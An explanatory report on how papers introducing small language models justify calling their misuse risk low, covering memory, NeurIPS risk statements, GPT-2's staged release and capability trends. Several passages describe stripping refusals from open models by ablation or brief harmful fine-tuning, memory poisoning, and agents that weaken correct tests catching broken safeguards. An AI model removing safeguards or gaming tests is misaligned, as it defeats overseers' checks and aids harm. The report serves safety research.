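# Memory, recall and misuse risk in small language models, and how papers justify calling that risk low

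## What do "small model", "recall" and "misuse risk" mean?

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from everything before it. With enough training text, it can answer questions, draft letters and write code. The most capable models run in data centres, while a small language model runs on a laptop, a phone or a single graphics card, and its developers often publish it for anyone to download. The paper that introduces such a model often includes a risk statement, which is a passage on possible misuse. It can be an impact statement, an ethics statement or a checklist answer. Some of these statements call the risk low because the model is small.

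*Mimir* (Schneider-Kamp, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) presents a Danish and English model with 1.78 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. The paper's ethics statement calls the risk of misuse marginal, given the model's small size. However, its main result is that size is a poor guide to performance on seven English tests, where Mimir v1.5 averages 77.8 and Qwen 3.5 9B, a model about five times as large, averages 77.1.

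Unlike Mimir, some small models have a special memory mechanism. In *Language Modeling with Learned Meta-Tokens*, Shah, Gupta and colleagues (2025) trained a 152-million-parameter model with extra marker tokens that help it find things in a text. After further training on the task, it picked the right item out of a set of lists 98.7% of the time, compared with 3.6% for a similar model without the markers. GPT-Neo, an older model with 125 million parameters, reached 81.2%, so the size of the gain depends heavily on the comparison. The paper's impact statement acknowledges some misuse risk and cites filtered training data as a safeguard, but doesn't argue that the model's small size limits the risk.

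Together, the two papers raise the question of whether a model's small size can keep misuse risk low if the model can recall far more than its size suggests. It could, for instance if nothing the model recalls is useful to someone who means harm, or if a web search would provide the same help. The answer depends on what "small model", "recall" and "misuse risk" mean, and researchers use all three terms loosely.

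### Parameters, tokens and compute

Each parameter is a number that the computer must hold in working memory, as *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) explains, so the parameter count largely determines which machines can run a model. Mimir's parameters take up about 3.6 gigabytes at two bytes each. Tokens are the words or parts of words into which software splits a text before the model processes it. The training text for the first version of Mimir contained 70.5 billion tokens, and the model went through it about six times.

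Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. For an ordinary model, a common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter per training token, or C ≈ 6ND, where C is training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Shah and colleagues trained their model on 98 billion tokens, which by this rule took about 9 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

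The rule assumes that a model uses every parameter once per token, but newer designs can use a parameter several times or not at all. Mimir passes each token through one stack of layers six times and through another twice, so it does more computation than its parameter count suggests. Other designs store many parameters but leave most of them unused for any given token. For these models, we have to distinguish active parameters, which are used for a given token, from total parameters, which are all those stored.

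*Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (Pouransari, Grangier and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, describes a small model attached to a much larger memory bank. The small model, called the anchor, is always loaded and has 160 million parameters. The memory bank holds 4.6 billion learned parameters, and the system loads about 18 million of them to suit each input. The model therefore has about 178 million active parameters and almost 4.8 billion in total. Training the anchor and memory bank together took less than 1.7 times the compute of training the anchor alone. *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024) uses up to 128 billion memory parameters, which add capacity without adding computation. If a paper gives only one figure for the "size" of such a model, readers can't tell both how many parameters it uses for each input and how many it has in total.

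### How small is small?

Researchers have not agreed on a size limit for small models, and *Towards a Small Language Model Lifecycle Framework* (2025) describes the definitions in use as inconsistent. *A Survey on Collaborative Mechanisms Between Large and Small Language Models* (2025) sets the limit at a few hundred million parameters. *Less Is More* (2026), which deals with models inside phone apps, sets it at 3 billion, although one of its examples has 3.8 billion. *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025) sets it at 7 billion because larger models typically need high-end graphics cards. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) defines a small model as one that fits on a common consumer device and answers one user quickly enough to be practical, which as of 2025 included most models under 10 billion parameters.

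The meaning of "small" also changes over time. GPT-2-XL, the largest version of the GPT-2 model that OpenAI released in 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters, fewer than Mimir has. The healthcare survey cites one definition that counts a model as small if it is 10 to 100 times smaller than the largest of its day.

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* says the SmolLM2 family, whose largest member has 1.7 billion parameters, matches 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier. If so, a parameter count that once justified calling a model too small to be dangerous may not justify it for a later model.

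In this report, a small language model is one that has up to roughly 10 billion parameters and can run on a laptop, a phone or a single graphics card. A model with a memory bank attached can be well under that limit in active parameters but over it in total parameters, so both counts matter.

### Four kinds of memory, and memorisation

"Memory" is an even broader term than "small". Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in Large Language Models*, define it as a lasting state, written during training or use, that the model can later address and that steadily influences the output. They divide it into four types according to where the state is stored and how the model accesses it.

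Parametric recall means producing a fact from a model's parameters, without consulting a document. For example, a language model running on a phone in flight mode could use parametric recall to answer that Albert Einstein was born on 14 March 1879. Pouransari and colleagues use this date as an example of knowledge that a 2-billion-parameter model stores permanently, whether or not its user ever needs it.

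Model size helps predict this kind of recall but does not fully determine it. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) examined how well models recall scholarly references and found that recall quality roughly follows σ(a log N + b log f + c), where σ is an S-shaped curve, N is the parameter count, f is how well the training data cover the topic, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Models at the bottom of the curve invent plausible-looking references, and recall levels off at the top. The fit accounts for about 60% of the variation across 16 models.

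In-context recall is a different ability, that of finding information in the text a model is given. If a tenant pastes a forty-page lease into a model and asks how much notice to give, the model has to find the relevant clause but needs no stored knowledge of the lease. The list test of Shah and colleagues measures only this ability, so a higher score on it is no evidence that the model has more stored knowledge of chemistry or any other subject.

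Mimir v1.5 and Qwen 3.5 9B have nearly equal average scores, but Mimir is better at answering from a supplied text and worse at recall. On DROP, where the answer depends on a passage supplied with the question, Mimir wins by 88.8 to 82.1. On MMLU, a set of exam questions across many subjects, it loses by 67.4 to 79.5.

Retrieval means fetching documents from an outside store and placing them in the model's input, as when a shop's chatbot looks up today's returns policy before it replies. The store can be very large without the model being large. RETRO, a 7.5-billion-parameter model from DeepMind with a large text database, performed comparably to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 at predicting text. Zhang and colleagues note that researchers disagree on whether retrieved documents belong to external or contextual memory. In practice, the documents move from external to contextual memory when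 the system fetches them, and the model then has to find the relevant line.

A memory bank gives the model a fetched block of parameters and adds no readable document to the input, so using it counts as parametric recall. It is easy to confuse with retrieval because both involve fetching. Fetched memory can improve recall substantially. When Pouransari and colleagues asked a 1.4-billion-parameter model for the atomic numbers of the elements that appear least often in its training data, fetched memory raised accuracy from 17% to 83%.

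The fourth kind is persistent memory, the notes or records a system keeps from one session to the next. For example, an assistant might record on Monday that its user does not eat meat and use that note on Friday to suggest a meatless dinner, without any change to the model's parameters.

Memorisation, in the sense that matters for copyright and privacy, is the ability to reproduce passages of the training data verbatim or nearly so. This differs from recalling facts, since a model may correctly state Einstein's birthday without being able to reproduce any sentence that contains it. Copying a paragraph that the user has just pasted in is not memorisation either. Zhang and colleagues trace the risk of memorisation to passages that recur often in the training data; removing duplicates reduces it. Schneider-Kamp and colleagues ran two memorisation audits on Mimir and found a negligible share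 of memorised responses, which they read as a sign of low copyright risk under the conditions they tested. The audits don't show what facts the model can state in its own words, and those may be all that a person with bad intentions wants.

### What misuse risk consists of

Misuse risk is the expected harm from people who deliberately use a model to do harm. As a piece of bookkeeping, one can write it as a sum over harmful uses,

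R = Σ nᵢ × pᵢ × sᵢ

where n is the number of attempts people make with the model, p the chance that an attempt succeeds, and s the damage if it does. Hardly anyone can fill in the numbers with confidence. The formula is still useful for seeing which term a given argument addresses.

The model's capabilities affect p. An inability argument is the claim that a model is safe to release because tests show it cannot do the harmful task. A parameter count can suggest how those tests would turn out, but it cannot replace them.

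The value of n depends on who can get the model and use it. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) points out that people need hardware, usable software and a model suited to their purpose, even after a model is published. It estimates that running Llama 3.1 405B locally takes at least eight specialised processors and $200,000, not counting the cost of servers. An 8-billion-parameter model from the DeepSeek-R1 family runs on a personal computer. The paper adds that powerful models on people's own devices are hard to monitor. Small size therefore raises n, because more people can try, unobserved and at almost no cost, but it probably also lowers p for difficult tasks.

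Guardrails are measures that limit harmful use, such as training a model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, or restricting access. The guardrails that matter are those that remain once someone else has a copy of the model. An open-weight model is one whose parameters (also called weights) anyone can download, run and retrain. A filter on the developer's website does not apply to a downloaded copy, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) stresses that nobody can withdraw all the copies or ensure that each receives a safety update.

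Severity needs to be assessed separately because a small probability (p) multiplied by a very large severity (s) can still be a large risk. Slightly better advice on a pathogen is a greater risk than slightly better phishing messages, even if the model improves the odds of success by the same amount in both cases.

A developer deciding whether to release a model has to judge its marginal risk, which is the misuse risk with the model in circulation minus the risk without it, given the models, search engines and books that people already have. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, experts broadly agree that this is how to judge the openness of models. Small models often do well on this measure, because someone who can already download a 9-billion-parameter model gains little from a weaker one of 2 billion, even if the weaker one would have been alarming on its own. But the difference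 still has to be estimated. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), which set out a framework for doing so, found existing research insufficient to characterise marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and bioweapons. Marginal risk in this technical sense can be of any size, even though "marginal" in everyday English means slight.

### Misuse and accident

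Misuse risk concerns people who intend harm. Much of the research on memory and safety instead measures unsafe behaviour that nobody wanted. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) gave six frontier models notes from earlier, legitimate sessions in which an agent had repaired out-of-date software tests. With those notes, the agents weakened correct tests that were catching broken safeguards. The danger is real, but the experiment involved no malicious user.

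*The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) covers models closer to the small ones discussed here, in four sizes from 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one set of tasks, the models scored close to chance without notes and between 94% and 100% with correct ones. Given an outdated note, they repeated the outdated value at least 92% of the time. When the conflict was explicit, the two smaller models still followed the old note in half the cases, while the two larger ones almost never did. Smaller models did worse on this measure, but the harm should not be counted as misuse, because it consists of a wrong answer to a person who wanted the right one.

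Papers on memory do not always separate misuse from error. *RecMem* (2026) does, treating the use of stored memories for profiling or surveillance as one risk and confident errors from faulty memories as another. *M+* (2025) discusses biased output, sensitive information kept too long and misuse in a single passage. The NeurIPS conference checklist, which *Rethinking How to Remember* (2026) reproduces, covers "(intentional or unintentional) misuse", a broader meaning than the one used here. Misuse and error also overlap in memory poisoning, which *RecMem* warns about. An attacker plants false entries in a system's memory and so exploits the readiness to trust bad notes that *The Memory Trust Gap* measured.

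## How do model papers argue that their misuse risk is low?

Researchers usually write risk statements because a conference requires them. The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) introduced a free-form statement of broader impacts in 2020 and replaced it with a checklist in 2021. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) requires a short impact statement at the end of each paper and provides a stock sentence for authors who see no consequences worth highlighting. Some papers, such as Mimir's, have an ethics statement instead.

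### What the NeurIPS checklist asks

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) reprints the checklist with NeurIPS's guidance to authors. The checklist has 16 questions, and authors answer each with "Yes", "No" or "N/A" and a short justification. Most of the questions concern research quality, such as whether the results have error bars, but two directly concern misuse.

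The question on broader impacts covers whether the paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society. According to the guidance, harm can come from a technology that works as intended, from one that gives wrong results, or from misuse. Authors do not have to cover every remote possibility. For example, a paper that improves the quality of a generative model should mention deepfakes, because the work could lead directly to that harm. This is not required for a generic way to train neural networks faster, even though it would also speed up the training of deepfake models.

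The question on safeguards asks what authors have done to responsibly release any data or models with "a high risk for misuse", such as pre-trained language models. The guidance suggests usage guidelines, restrictions on access and safety filters. Authors can answer "N/A", which means "that the paper poses no such risks". "Such risks" refers to a high risk of misuse, so an author who answers "N/A" claims only that the risk is not high. Some authors go further and write that there is no risk at all.

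Neither question requires evidence. The checklist requires papers to report the statistical uncertainty, settings and computing time of their experiments, but for misuse the authors' judgement is enough. A paper can therefore comply fully by making an unsupported statement, and a one-line answer doesn't mean its authors broke a rule.

### Phishing and filtered data

Shah and colleagues built their 152-million-parameter model to find information in long texts, and their Broader Impacts Statement begins with the possible benefits. They anticipate "more capable, leaner language models" that could handle legal and medical documents, long conversations and large codebases without huge architectures or expensive further training, and they present small size there only as a benefit.

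The authors then warn that progress in handling long texts could lead to misuse and unintended harm. For example, they write that a better grasp of long contexts "can fuel phishing text". Phishing is fraud using messages that seem to come from someone the victim trusts. A model that could keep track of a long email thread might write a more convincing phishing message.

The only protection they mention concerns the training data. They write that models trained on unprocessed text may produce profanity, but that their own work avoids this because it uses "standard, pre-filtered corpora". The corpus was C4, a cleaned collection of web pages. They encourage others to audit their training data first. The statement proposes no refusal training, output filter or limit on access, and the paper has no checklist.

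Filtering harmful text out of the training data is poorly suited to preventing phishing, because phishing messages are usually polite and the details that make one convincing would come from text that the fraudster supplies. Filtering would make the risk of phishing low only if a model couldn't write a deceptive message without having read harmful text in training. Shah and colleagues neither claim this nor call the misuse risk low.

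This particular model's misuse risk is probably low. The authors trained it further on artificial tasks, such as naming the third item in a list of professions, and its scores on those tasks give no reason to think it can write a usable email. But the statement doesn't include this argument from the model's general weakness.

### Too small to be dangerous

Arguing from size is convenient in a short statement, such as Mimir's ethics statement, because it requires only one number. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, combine size with claims about their models' data and purpose. They trained about 1,900 models to study how to predict a language model's error from its parameter count and the amount of training text. The models have between 5 million and 76.5 million parameters, and anyone can download them.

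The paper answers "Yes" to the question on safeguards and gives three reasons to think misuse risk is low: the training texts are public and prefiltered, the models are "too small for dual-use capabilities" (those useful for harm as well as for good), and the accompanying code is for fitting curves rather than running a service. Its discussion adds that the models are "diagnostic data points, not deployable models".

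Kricheli and colleagues offer these as reasons why their models need no safeguard of the kind the checklist suggests, such as a usage rule, an access restriction or a filter added before release. "N/A" would have suited that argument better. As it stands, a tally of checklist answers would put the paper among those whose models have safeguards.

The argument from size depends on the unstated premise that no model with so few parameters can do serious harm, however long its developers train it and whatever a user adds to it later. If that is true, p, the chance of success in the risk formula, is close to zero for every serious harm. The premise is easy to believe for a model with 76.5 million parameters, about a twentieth the size of GPT-2-XL, which dates from 2019.

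However, these models are also weak because they were trained on little data for their size. Kricheli and colleagues trained their largest models on six to seven tokens per parameter. A common rule of thumb is about 20. Shah and colleagues used 98 billion tokens, or about 645 per parameter. A model of the same size trained on a hundred times as much data would very likely be more capable, so a parameter count that goes with low risk in one paper may not do so in another.

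The point about public data supports a different conclusion, that the model's marginal risk comes from making public knowledge easier to find and use. A model trained only on public texts can't reveal a secret. Filtering may also have removed some of that public knowledge, but the safeguards paragraph doesn't specify what the filters took out.

The remark that the models are not deployable concerns n, the number of attempts. It describes what the authors intend, which someone with bad intentions can ignore. If n stays low, it will be because the models are of little use to anyone, so this argument again depends on their size and training.

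The strength of the claim also varies within the paper. In one checklist answer, the misuse risk of the released models is "negligible", while in another the models "pose no dual-use risk". Only the first wording allows for a small risk that nobody has measured.

### Trained on too little to be dangerous

Krestnikov bases the case for low misuse risk on the models' training data instead of their size. The largest model in the paper has 3.08 billion parameters, more than Mimir. Krestnikov tests whether a model trained on both right and wrong solutions to the same maths problem learns to prefer the right one. Krestnikov answers "N/A" to the question on safeguards, saying the models have "no capabilities beyond the narrow experimental domain and pose no misuse risk".

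This argument is convincing for most of the models. The core models trained only on 5,000 worked maths problems of four types, including factoring and solving equations, so they can't have learned chemistry or the tone of a bank's emails. They process text one character at a time and trained for 5,000 steps, each with 32 sequences of 256 tokens. That is about 41 million tokens in total, less than a two-thousandth of what Shah and colleagues used.

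The 3.08-billion-parameter model was also trained only on synthetic maths. It has over 70% more parameters than Mimir but is presumably of almost no use to a criminal, whereas Mimir can answer questions on many subjects. The difference comes from what the two models learned, so a low parameter count can't be what makes Krestnikov's model harmless.

This "N/A" is based on the premise that a model's abilities are limited to what its training data cover, which is less reassuring when the data are broader. Krestnikov also trained models on filtered web pages mixed with synthetic maths, and others on paragraphs from Wikipedia, some with the names swapped. In the justification, Krestnikov mentions the web pages but not Wikipedia, and makes the same claim about every model. A 490-million-parameter model trained on web pages may well be harmless, but the narrowness of its data is no longer a good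 explanation.

The argument also assumes that nobody will train the models further on other data, which is a large assumption for an open-weight model. However, the paper's list of new assets contains code, data-generation scripts and the outputs of individual runs, but no trained models. Other people can't misuse an unreleased model, so this would have been a stronger justification for "N/A" than the one Krestnikov gives.

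The findings themselves carry a separate risk. The largest core model leaned towards the right answer when the wrong answers were random, but the models mostly showed no such preference when the wrong answers followed one consistent rule. Someone who wants to plant false information in training data could conclude that consistent lies are more likely to survive. Krestnikov acknowledges this risk in the answer on broader impacts and weighs it against the value of the results to people who select training data.

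The same checklist therefore describes the models as posing no misuse risk and the results as something that might help someone spread misinformation. Both can be true, because the risk from a published idea doesn't depend on the size of the model used to test it. This matters especially for papers on memory, whose main product is often a method. If a memory mechanism works in a model with 152 million parameters, other people can try it in a much larger one, and a statement about the small model's abilities doesn't cover that possibility.

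### The danger lies with larger models

In the impact statement of *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models*, Rainone, Bakker and Memisevic (2025) list damage by bad actors, misinformation, job losses, concentration of power and an AI takeover as risks. They argue that most of these risks "seem driven by the capabilities and proliferation" of frontier models, the most powerful models of their day. They conclude that their own work, on models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, does not meaningfully increase the risks, except possibly by spreading capabilities to more people.

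That exception is close to the purpose of the paper. Rainone and colleagues train small models to repair broken Python programs in a text editor, making one edit at a time and seeing after each edit which tests still fail. They compared the trained models with the original models, which had to repair each program in one go after seeing three examples. On 1,317 test tasks, training raised the success rate from 1.3% to 7.8% for a 1-billion-parameter model and from 6.9% to 13.8% for a 3-billion-parameter model. Training the smaller model required only 16 gigabytes of graphics memory. A method that makes small models better at a task on modest equipment spreads capability, whether or not anyone uses it for harm.

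Yet the results support the claim of low risk better than the impact statement does. The original 8-billion-parameter model repaired 33.4% of the programs, more than twice as many as the improved 3-billion-parameter model. Anyone who can run the larger model would gain nothing on this task from the improved smaller ones. The new method also lowered the larger model's score to 21.7%, so these results give no sign that the method would strengthen frontier models.

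The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, because Rainone and colleagues compressed the 8-billion-parameter model and chose a version that already follows instructions. Repairing short programs is also a harmless task, so scores on it are only weak evidence of how useful a model would be for writing malicious code. Even so, an argument about marginal risk should rest on this kind of measured comparison.

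The argument in the impact statement assumes instead that serious harm requires the abilities of a frontier model. This is plausible for the gravest harms on the list, since a 3-billion-parameter model that fails most simple programming tasks is very unlikely to take over anything. It is less plausible for misinformation, where a moderately good model used by many people could be enough. The argument covers the most severe harms but includes little about lesser ones that far more people could attempt.

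Rainone and colleagues hope that wider access to AI will offset the risk of its spread to bad actors. Kricheli and colleagues similarly argue that their warning against overconfident predictions offsets any contribution to faster AI progress. Arguing that a benefit offsets a risk concedes that there is some risk, and does not show that it is low. The argument also needs estimates of both the benefit and the risk, which neither statement provides. It matters, too, who bears the risk. A student's gain from running a better coding assistant on an old computer does not compensate the victim of a fraud.

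### When the statement names memory as a risk

*M+* adds a long-term memory to a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, which lets the model retain facts over more than 160,000 tokens, up from under 20,000. In its impact statement, *M+* warns that the larger memory could raise concerns about safety, reliability and fairness, for example if biased content spreads over long texts or the model stores sensitive information "for unintended durations".

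The second example follows from M+'s design. MemoryLLM, which M+ builds on, discards a random part of its memory each time it takes in new text. M+ moves that part into a long-term store and deletes the oldest entries only when the store is full. If a user mentions a medical diagnosis, some trace of it may therefore remain until enough new text displaces it. This is mainly a privacy problem, but it could become misuse if someone else gained access to the system and asked it about the user.

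The statement contains a call for "robust safeguards" to prevent misuse, including continuing oversight and measures against bias, but doesn't specify who should provide them. Since the code is public, the task would fall to whoever builds a product with it, and the recommendation lowers the risk only if they follow it.

The statement ends with a prediction of no other significant effects beyond those "already inherent to LLMs". This compares the model with ordinary language models, as a judgement of marginal risk should, but the paper's experiments measure recall, speed and memory use, not the change in risk. The unstated premise is that anyone who accepts the risks of the Llama model without the added memory can also accept the risks of the model with it. The statement's warning about larger memories gives some reason to doubt this premise.

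In these examples, the papers that add a memory mechanism name risks from longer contexts or better retention, while the papers that argue that misuse risk is low because the model is small, including Mimir's, don't add such a mechanism.

### How much should a short statement have to prove?

These papers are examples of several ways to argue that risk is low. They are not a survey, so they can't show how many papers on small models argue this or which argument is most common.

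Treating the statements as failed risk assessments would also be unfair. A checklist answer is a few lines at the end of a paper about something else, and the NeurIPS guidance accepts that many papers need no safeguards. A proper assessment would require a list of harmful tasks, experts who can judge the model's answers, and tests before and after further training. Krestnikov, who has no co-authors, used about 45 hours of computing on a single high-end processor for the latest round of experiments. Testing whether those models could help with cyberattacks or pathogens could easily have taken more work than the experiments, and would almost certainly have found no such ability.

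If everyone had to run such tests, researchers would spend time testing models that nobody would choose for a crime, and small university groups would find it harder to publish. For a model that can only do arithmetic, one sentence is enough to explain why the risk is low.

This defence is weaker for a downloadable general-purpose model, such as Mimir, and for a memory method that others can add to a larger model. In those cases, readers need to know which harmful tasks the authors considered and why the release would not help with them, and they can't learn either from a parameter count.

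## Is a smaller model less useful to someone who means harm?

In 2019, OpenAI released four versions of its language model GPT-2 in order of size, smallest first. They had 124 million, 355 million, 774 million and 1.5 billion parameters. In February it published only the smallest, because it feared that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate someone by email or automate abuse on social media. It released the next two in May and August, and the largest in November.

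*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that larger versions of GPT-2 tended to write more coherent text, so OpenAI expected them to be more useful for harm. OpenAI released the smallest version first, which gave researchers nine months to look for problems before the largest came out. In that time, they monitored online forums and found people discussing misuse, but these people seemed to know little about machine learning, and there was no sign that anyone was writing code for it. Solaiman and colleagues call the evidence of planned misuse minimal, though they couldn't rule out work by governments or sophisticated criminals.

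Their report also describes a study in which Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell University asked people to rate news stories written by three sizes of GPT-2. Readers found hand-picked stories from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66% of the time. For the two larger versions the figure was about 75%, close to that for real *New York Times* articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking, going from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than going from 355 million to 774 million. The larger versions got more facts right, but readers cared more about whether a story was plausible.

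The smallest version, which OpenAI thought safe enough to release first, could also be misused. Solaiman and colleagues cite work by Adelani and colleagues, who trained it further and used it to generate convincing fake reviews for Yelp and Amazon.

Comparing different models by size is harder than comparing versions of one model. GROVER, a model from the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence and the University of Washington, specialised in news. According to Solaiman and colleagues, it wrote believable news more reliably than GPT-2 because of its training data, while GPT-2's broader training might make it easier to misuse in other ways. They thought it unclear how to compare the misuse potential of two such models, especially as users can train both further. OpenAI's rule had the advantage of comparing four models with the same design and training data. Calling a model safe because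 it is small means comparing it with models that may differ from it in both.

### Testing dangerous knowledge and willingness

Some of the best evidence that larger models are more useful for harm comes from *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), by Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues, from the research organisation FAR.AI. They tested Llama 3 models with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters to find out how well each could give accurate help with a harmful request. They measured knowledge and willingness separately because they knew of no test with realistic weapons questions and expert answers, and publishing one could itself be dangerous.

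They tested knowledge with the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a set of nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are harmless but test knowledge related to dangerous topics. The researchers counted the option the model rated most probable as its answer, so a tendency to refuse would not lower its score.

For willingness, they asked openly dangerous questions, including 283 about biological weapons, and used another language model to judge whether each reply complied. They then multiplied the two results,

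E = a × c

where a is accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, c is the share of dangerous requests with which the model complies, and E is the estimate of what they call "effective dangerous capabilities".

The researchers measured E before and after removing the models' guardrails. One method was a short round of training on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers. Another, refusal ablation, edits the parameters to suppress an internal signal linked to refusing and requires no further training. Neither had much effect on accuracy, but both greatly increased compliance. The results for biology were:

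| Llama model | Accuracy after ablation | Compliance as released | Compliance after ablation | E after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 56% | 2% | 67% | 0.38 |
| 3 billion | 66% | 3% | 85% | 0.56 |
| 8 billion | 74% | 0% | 98% | 0.73 |
| 70 billion (version 3.3) | 82% | 18% | 99% | 0.81 |

The researchers could not apply ablation to the 405-billion-parameter model. After training on the 51 harmful requests, it scored 0.68, compared with 0.64 for the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.33 for the smallest.

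Larger models score higher once the guardrails are removed, and the Qwen 2.5 family shows a similar pattern. But the gains shrink as models grow. After ablation, the 8-billion-parameter Llama, which is small by the definition used here, scores about nine-tenths as high as a model almost nine times as large.

Knowledge also explains only part of the gap. Accuracy and compliance each rise by a factor of about 1.5 between the 1-billion and 70-billion-parameter models, so roughly half of the difference in E arises because ablation worked better on the larger model. A more effective way to make the smallest model comply would narrow the gap without teaching it any biology.

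### Why a small model can score above a large one

The ranking can reverse if one model has guardrails and the other doesn't. The figures in this table are invented to show how:

| Invented model | Accuracy | Compliance | E | E corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, no guardrails | 55% | 90% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| Large, with guardrails | 85% | 10% | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Large, guardrails removed | 85% | 95% | 0.81 | 0.76 |
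| Pure guesser | 25% | 100% | 0.25 | 0.00 |

The small model knows less than the large one but answers nine times as many dangerous requests, so its score is higher. The last row shows a flaw in the measure. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of the questions right by guessing. If it never refuses, it scores 0.25, well above the large model with guardrails, although its answers are useless.

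A simple correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or picks one of the four options at random. The share of answers it knows is then

k = (a − 0.25) / 0.75

and k replaces a in the product. The guesser's score falls to zero, while the small model still beats the guarded large one. Applied to the real Llama results, the correction lowers the score of the 1-billion-parameter model from 0.38 to 0.28 and that of the 70-billion-parameter model from 0.81 to 0.75. The larger model's lead grows from about 2.2 times to 2.7 times, so correcting for guesses strengthens the case that size matters.

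The Qwen models show the same reversal as the invented ones. As released, the version with 1.5 billion parameters complied with 75% of the requests about biological weapons, and the version with 72 billion complied with 21%. After the correction for guessing, the smaller model still scores higher, at 0.42 compared with 0.17. But if anyone can download both models, it is fairer to compare the small model with the large one without its guardrails, and then the large one scores higher. How well guardrails hold up after release is therefore a separate question from model size.

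Dombrowski and colleagues stress that E is only a proxy. It assumes a model answers dangerous questions as accurately as harmless ones, and if models are worse at the dangerous ones, E is too high. Picking the right option is also easier than writing correct instructions. On open-ended trivia questions, where another model graded the answers, the 1-billion-parameter Llama scored 80% and the 70-billion-parameter one 97%. The study didn't test whether any of the models would help a person more than a search engine would, so it is better evidence for ranking models by size than for judging any one of them dangerous or safe.

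### How fast small models improve

That ranking compares models from roughly the same period, and small models keep improving. In *Small models, big threats*, RAND researcher Puri (2026) measured how fast, using results for more than 5,000 open models from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Each model had an average score on six tests of skills such as following instructions, mathematics and expert-level science. For each score, Puri tracked how large a model had to be to reach it.

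The model size needed to average 35% on the leaderboard fell about tenfold in a year. The best model averaged only 52%, so 35% was a respectable result. Puri notes that developers may have tuned models to do well on such tests without making them more useful. Puri's "low-compute" models have up to 30 billion parameters, three times this report's limit for a small model, so not all of the findings apply to small models.

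In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that models able to run on one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 matched the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The lag was about seven months on two tests of knowledge and reasoning, and about twelve months on a ranking based on users' preferences. Such a card can hold a compressed model with up to roughly 40 billion parameters. Epoch AI warns that the real lag may be longer, because developers are more likely to optimise small open models for particular tests.

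Its data also include models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions, Mistral 7B scored 18% in October 2023, no better than guessing. Llama 3 8B scored 30% in April 2024, and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 scored 61% in May 2025. GPT-4, which Epoch AI lists at 1.8 trillion parameters, scored 31% in June 2023. Within two years, a model that fits on a laptop had roughly doubled the score of a leading model more than 200 times its size.

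More recent figures cover open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI finds that the best of them have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. Its research collection, *Open-weight models*, puts the lag in computer security at six to seven months. These figures don't measure how far behind small models are, but they do show how soon other developers can download and use strong models, including to train smaller ones.

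More training data is one likely reason for the improvement. The same collection reports that the amount of training data per active parameter in open-weight models has about tripled each year since 2022. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of running leading models at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. Part of that drop comes from better hardware and competition between companies, so the efficiency of the models themselves has improved more slowly.

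### Better reasoning, but no more facts

Small models have improved more at reasoning than at recalling facts. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested factual recall in 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026, and found that newer models recalled facts no better than older ones of the same size. On reasoning tests, ability per parameter is reported to double about every three and a half months. If recall had kept pace, scores at a fixed size would have risen by about 15 percentage points a year. The measured rise was between one and two points a year, too little to distinguish from zero.

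Facts seem to take up room in a model's parameters in a way that reasoning methods don't. If so, a new 8-billion-parameter model may be far better than an old one at working through a problem and still lack an obscure fact the solution depends on. Small size therefore remains some reason to expect a model to be less useful for harms that require specialist knowledge, even as small models get better at reasoning. But memory banks are meant to overcome this limit, so this evidence can't support calling a model with one low-risk without further tests.

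The link between training compute and ability also varies by task. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the best score that models could reach with a given amount of training compute. They fitted their estimates to older models and checked them against newer ones. The errors were below 2% on four of six tests, but in mathematics the best scores kept rising for the same compute. Epoch AI estimates a much broader gain, with the training compute needed for a given level of general ability falling about sixfold each year.

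The two results are hard to compare. Zhang and colleagues look at separate tests and count only the compute used in pre-training, the main stage in which a model learns from text. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single index and analyses leading models. Both results are consistent with the possibility that a small model could become much better at some tasks while barely changing at others. A developer who argues that a model is low-risk because it is small therefore needs to say which ability a harmful task would require.

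### Harms that need little ability and harms that need a lot

Bulk phishing requires only fluent, believable messages, and it can succeed even if most of them fail. Puri cites an experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) in which open models with as few as 7 billion parameters wrote political messages that persuaded people more than a human comparison group did, and about as well as many larger models. Political persuasion isn't fraud, but the result fits the GPT-2 finding that gains in believability shrink as models grow.

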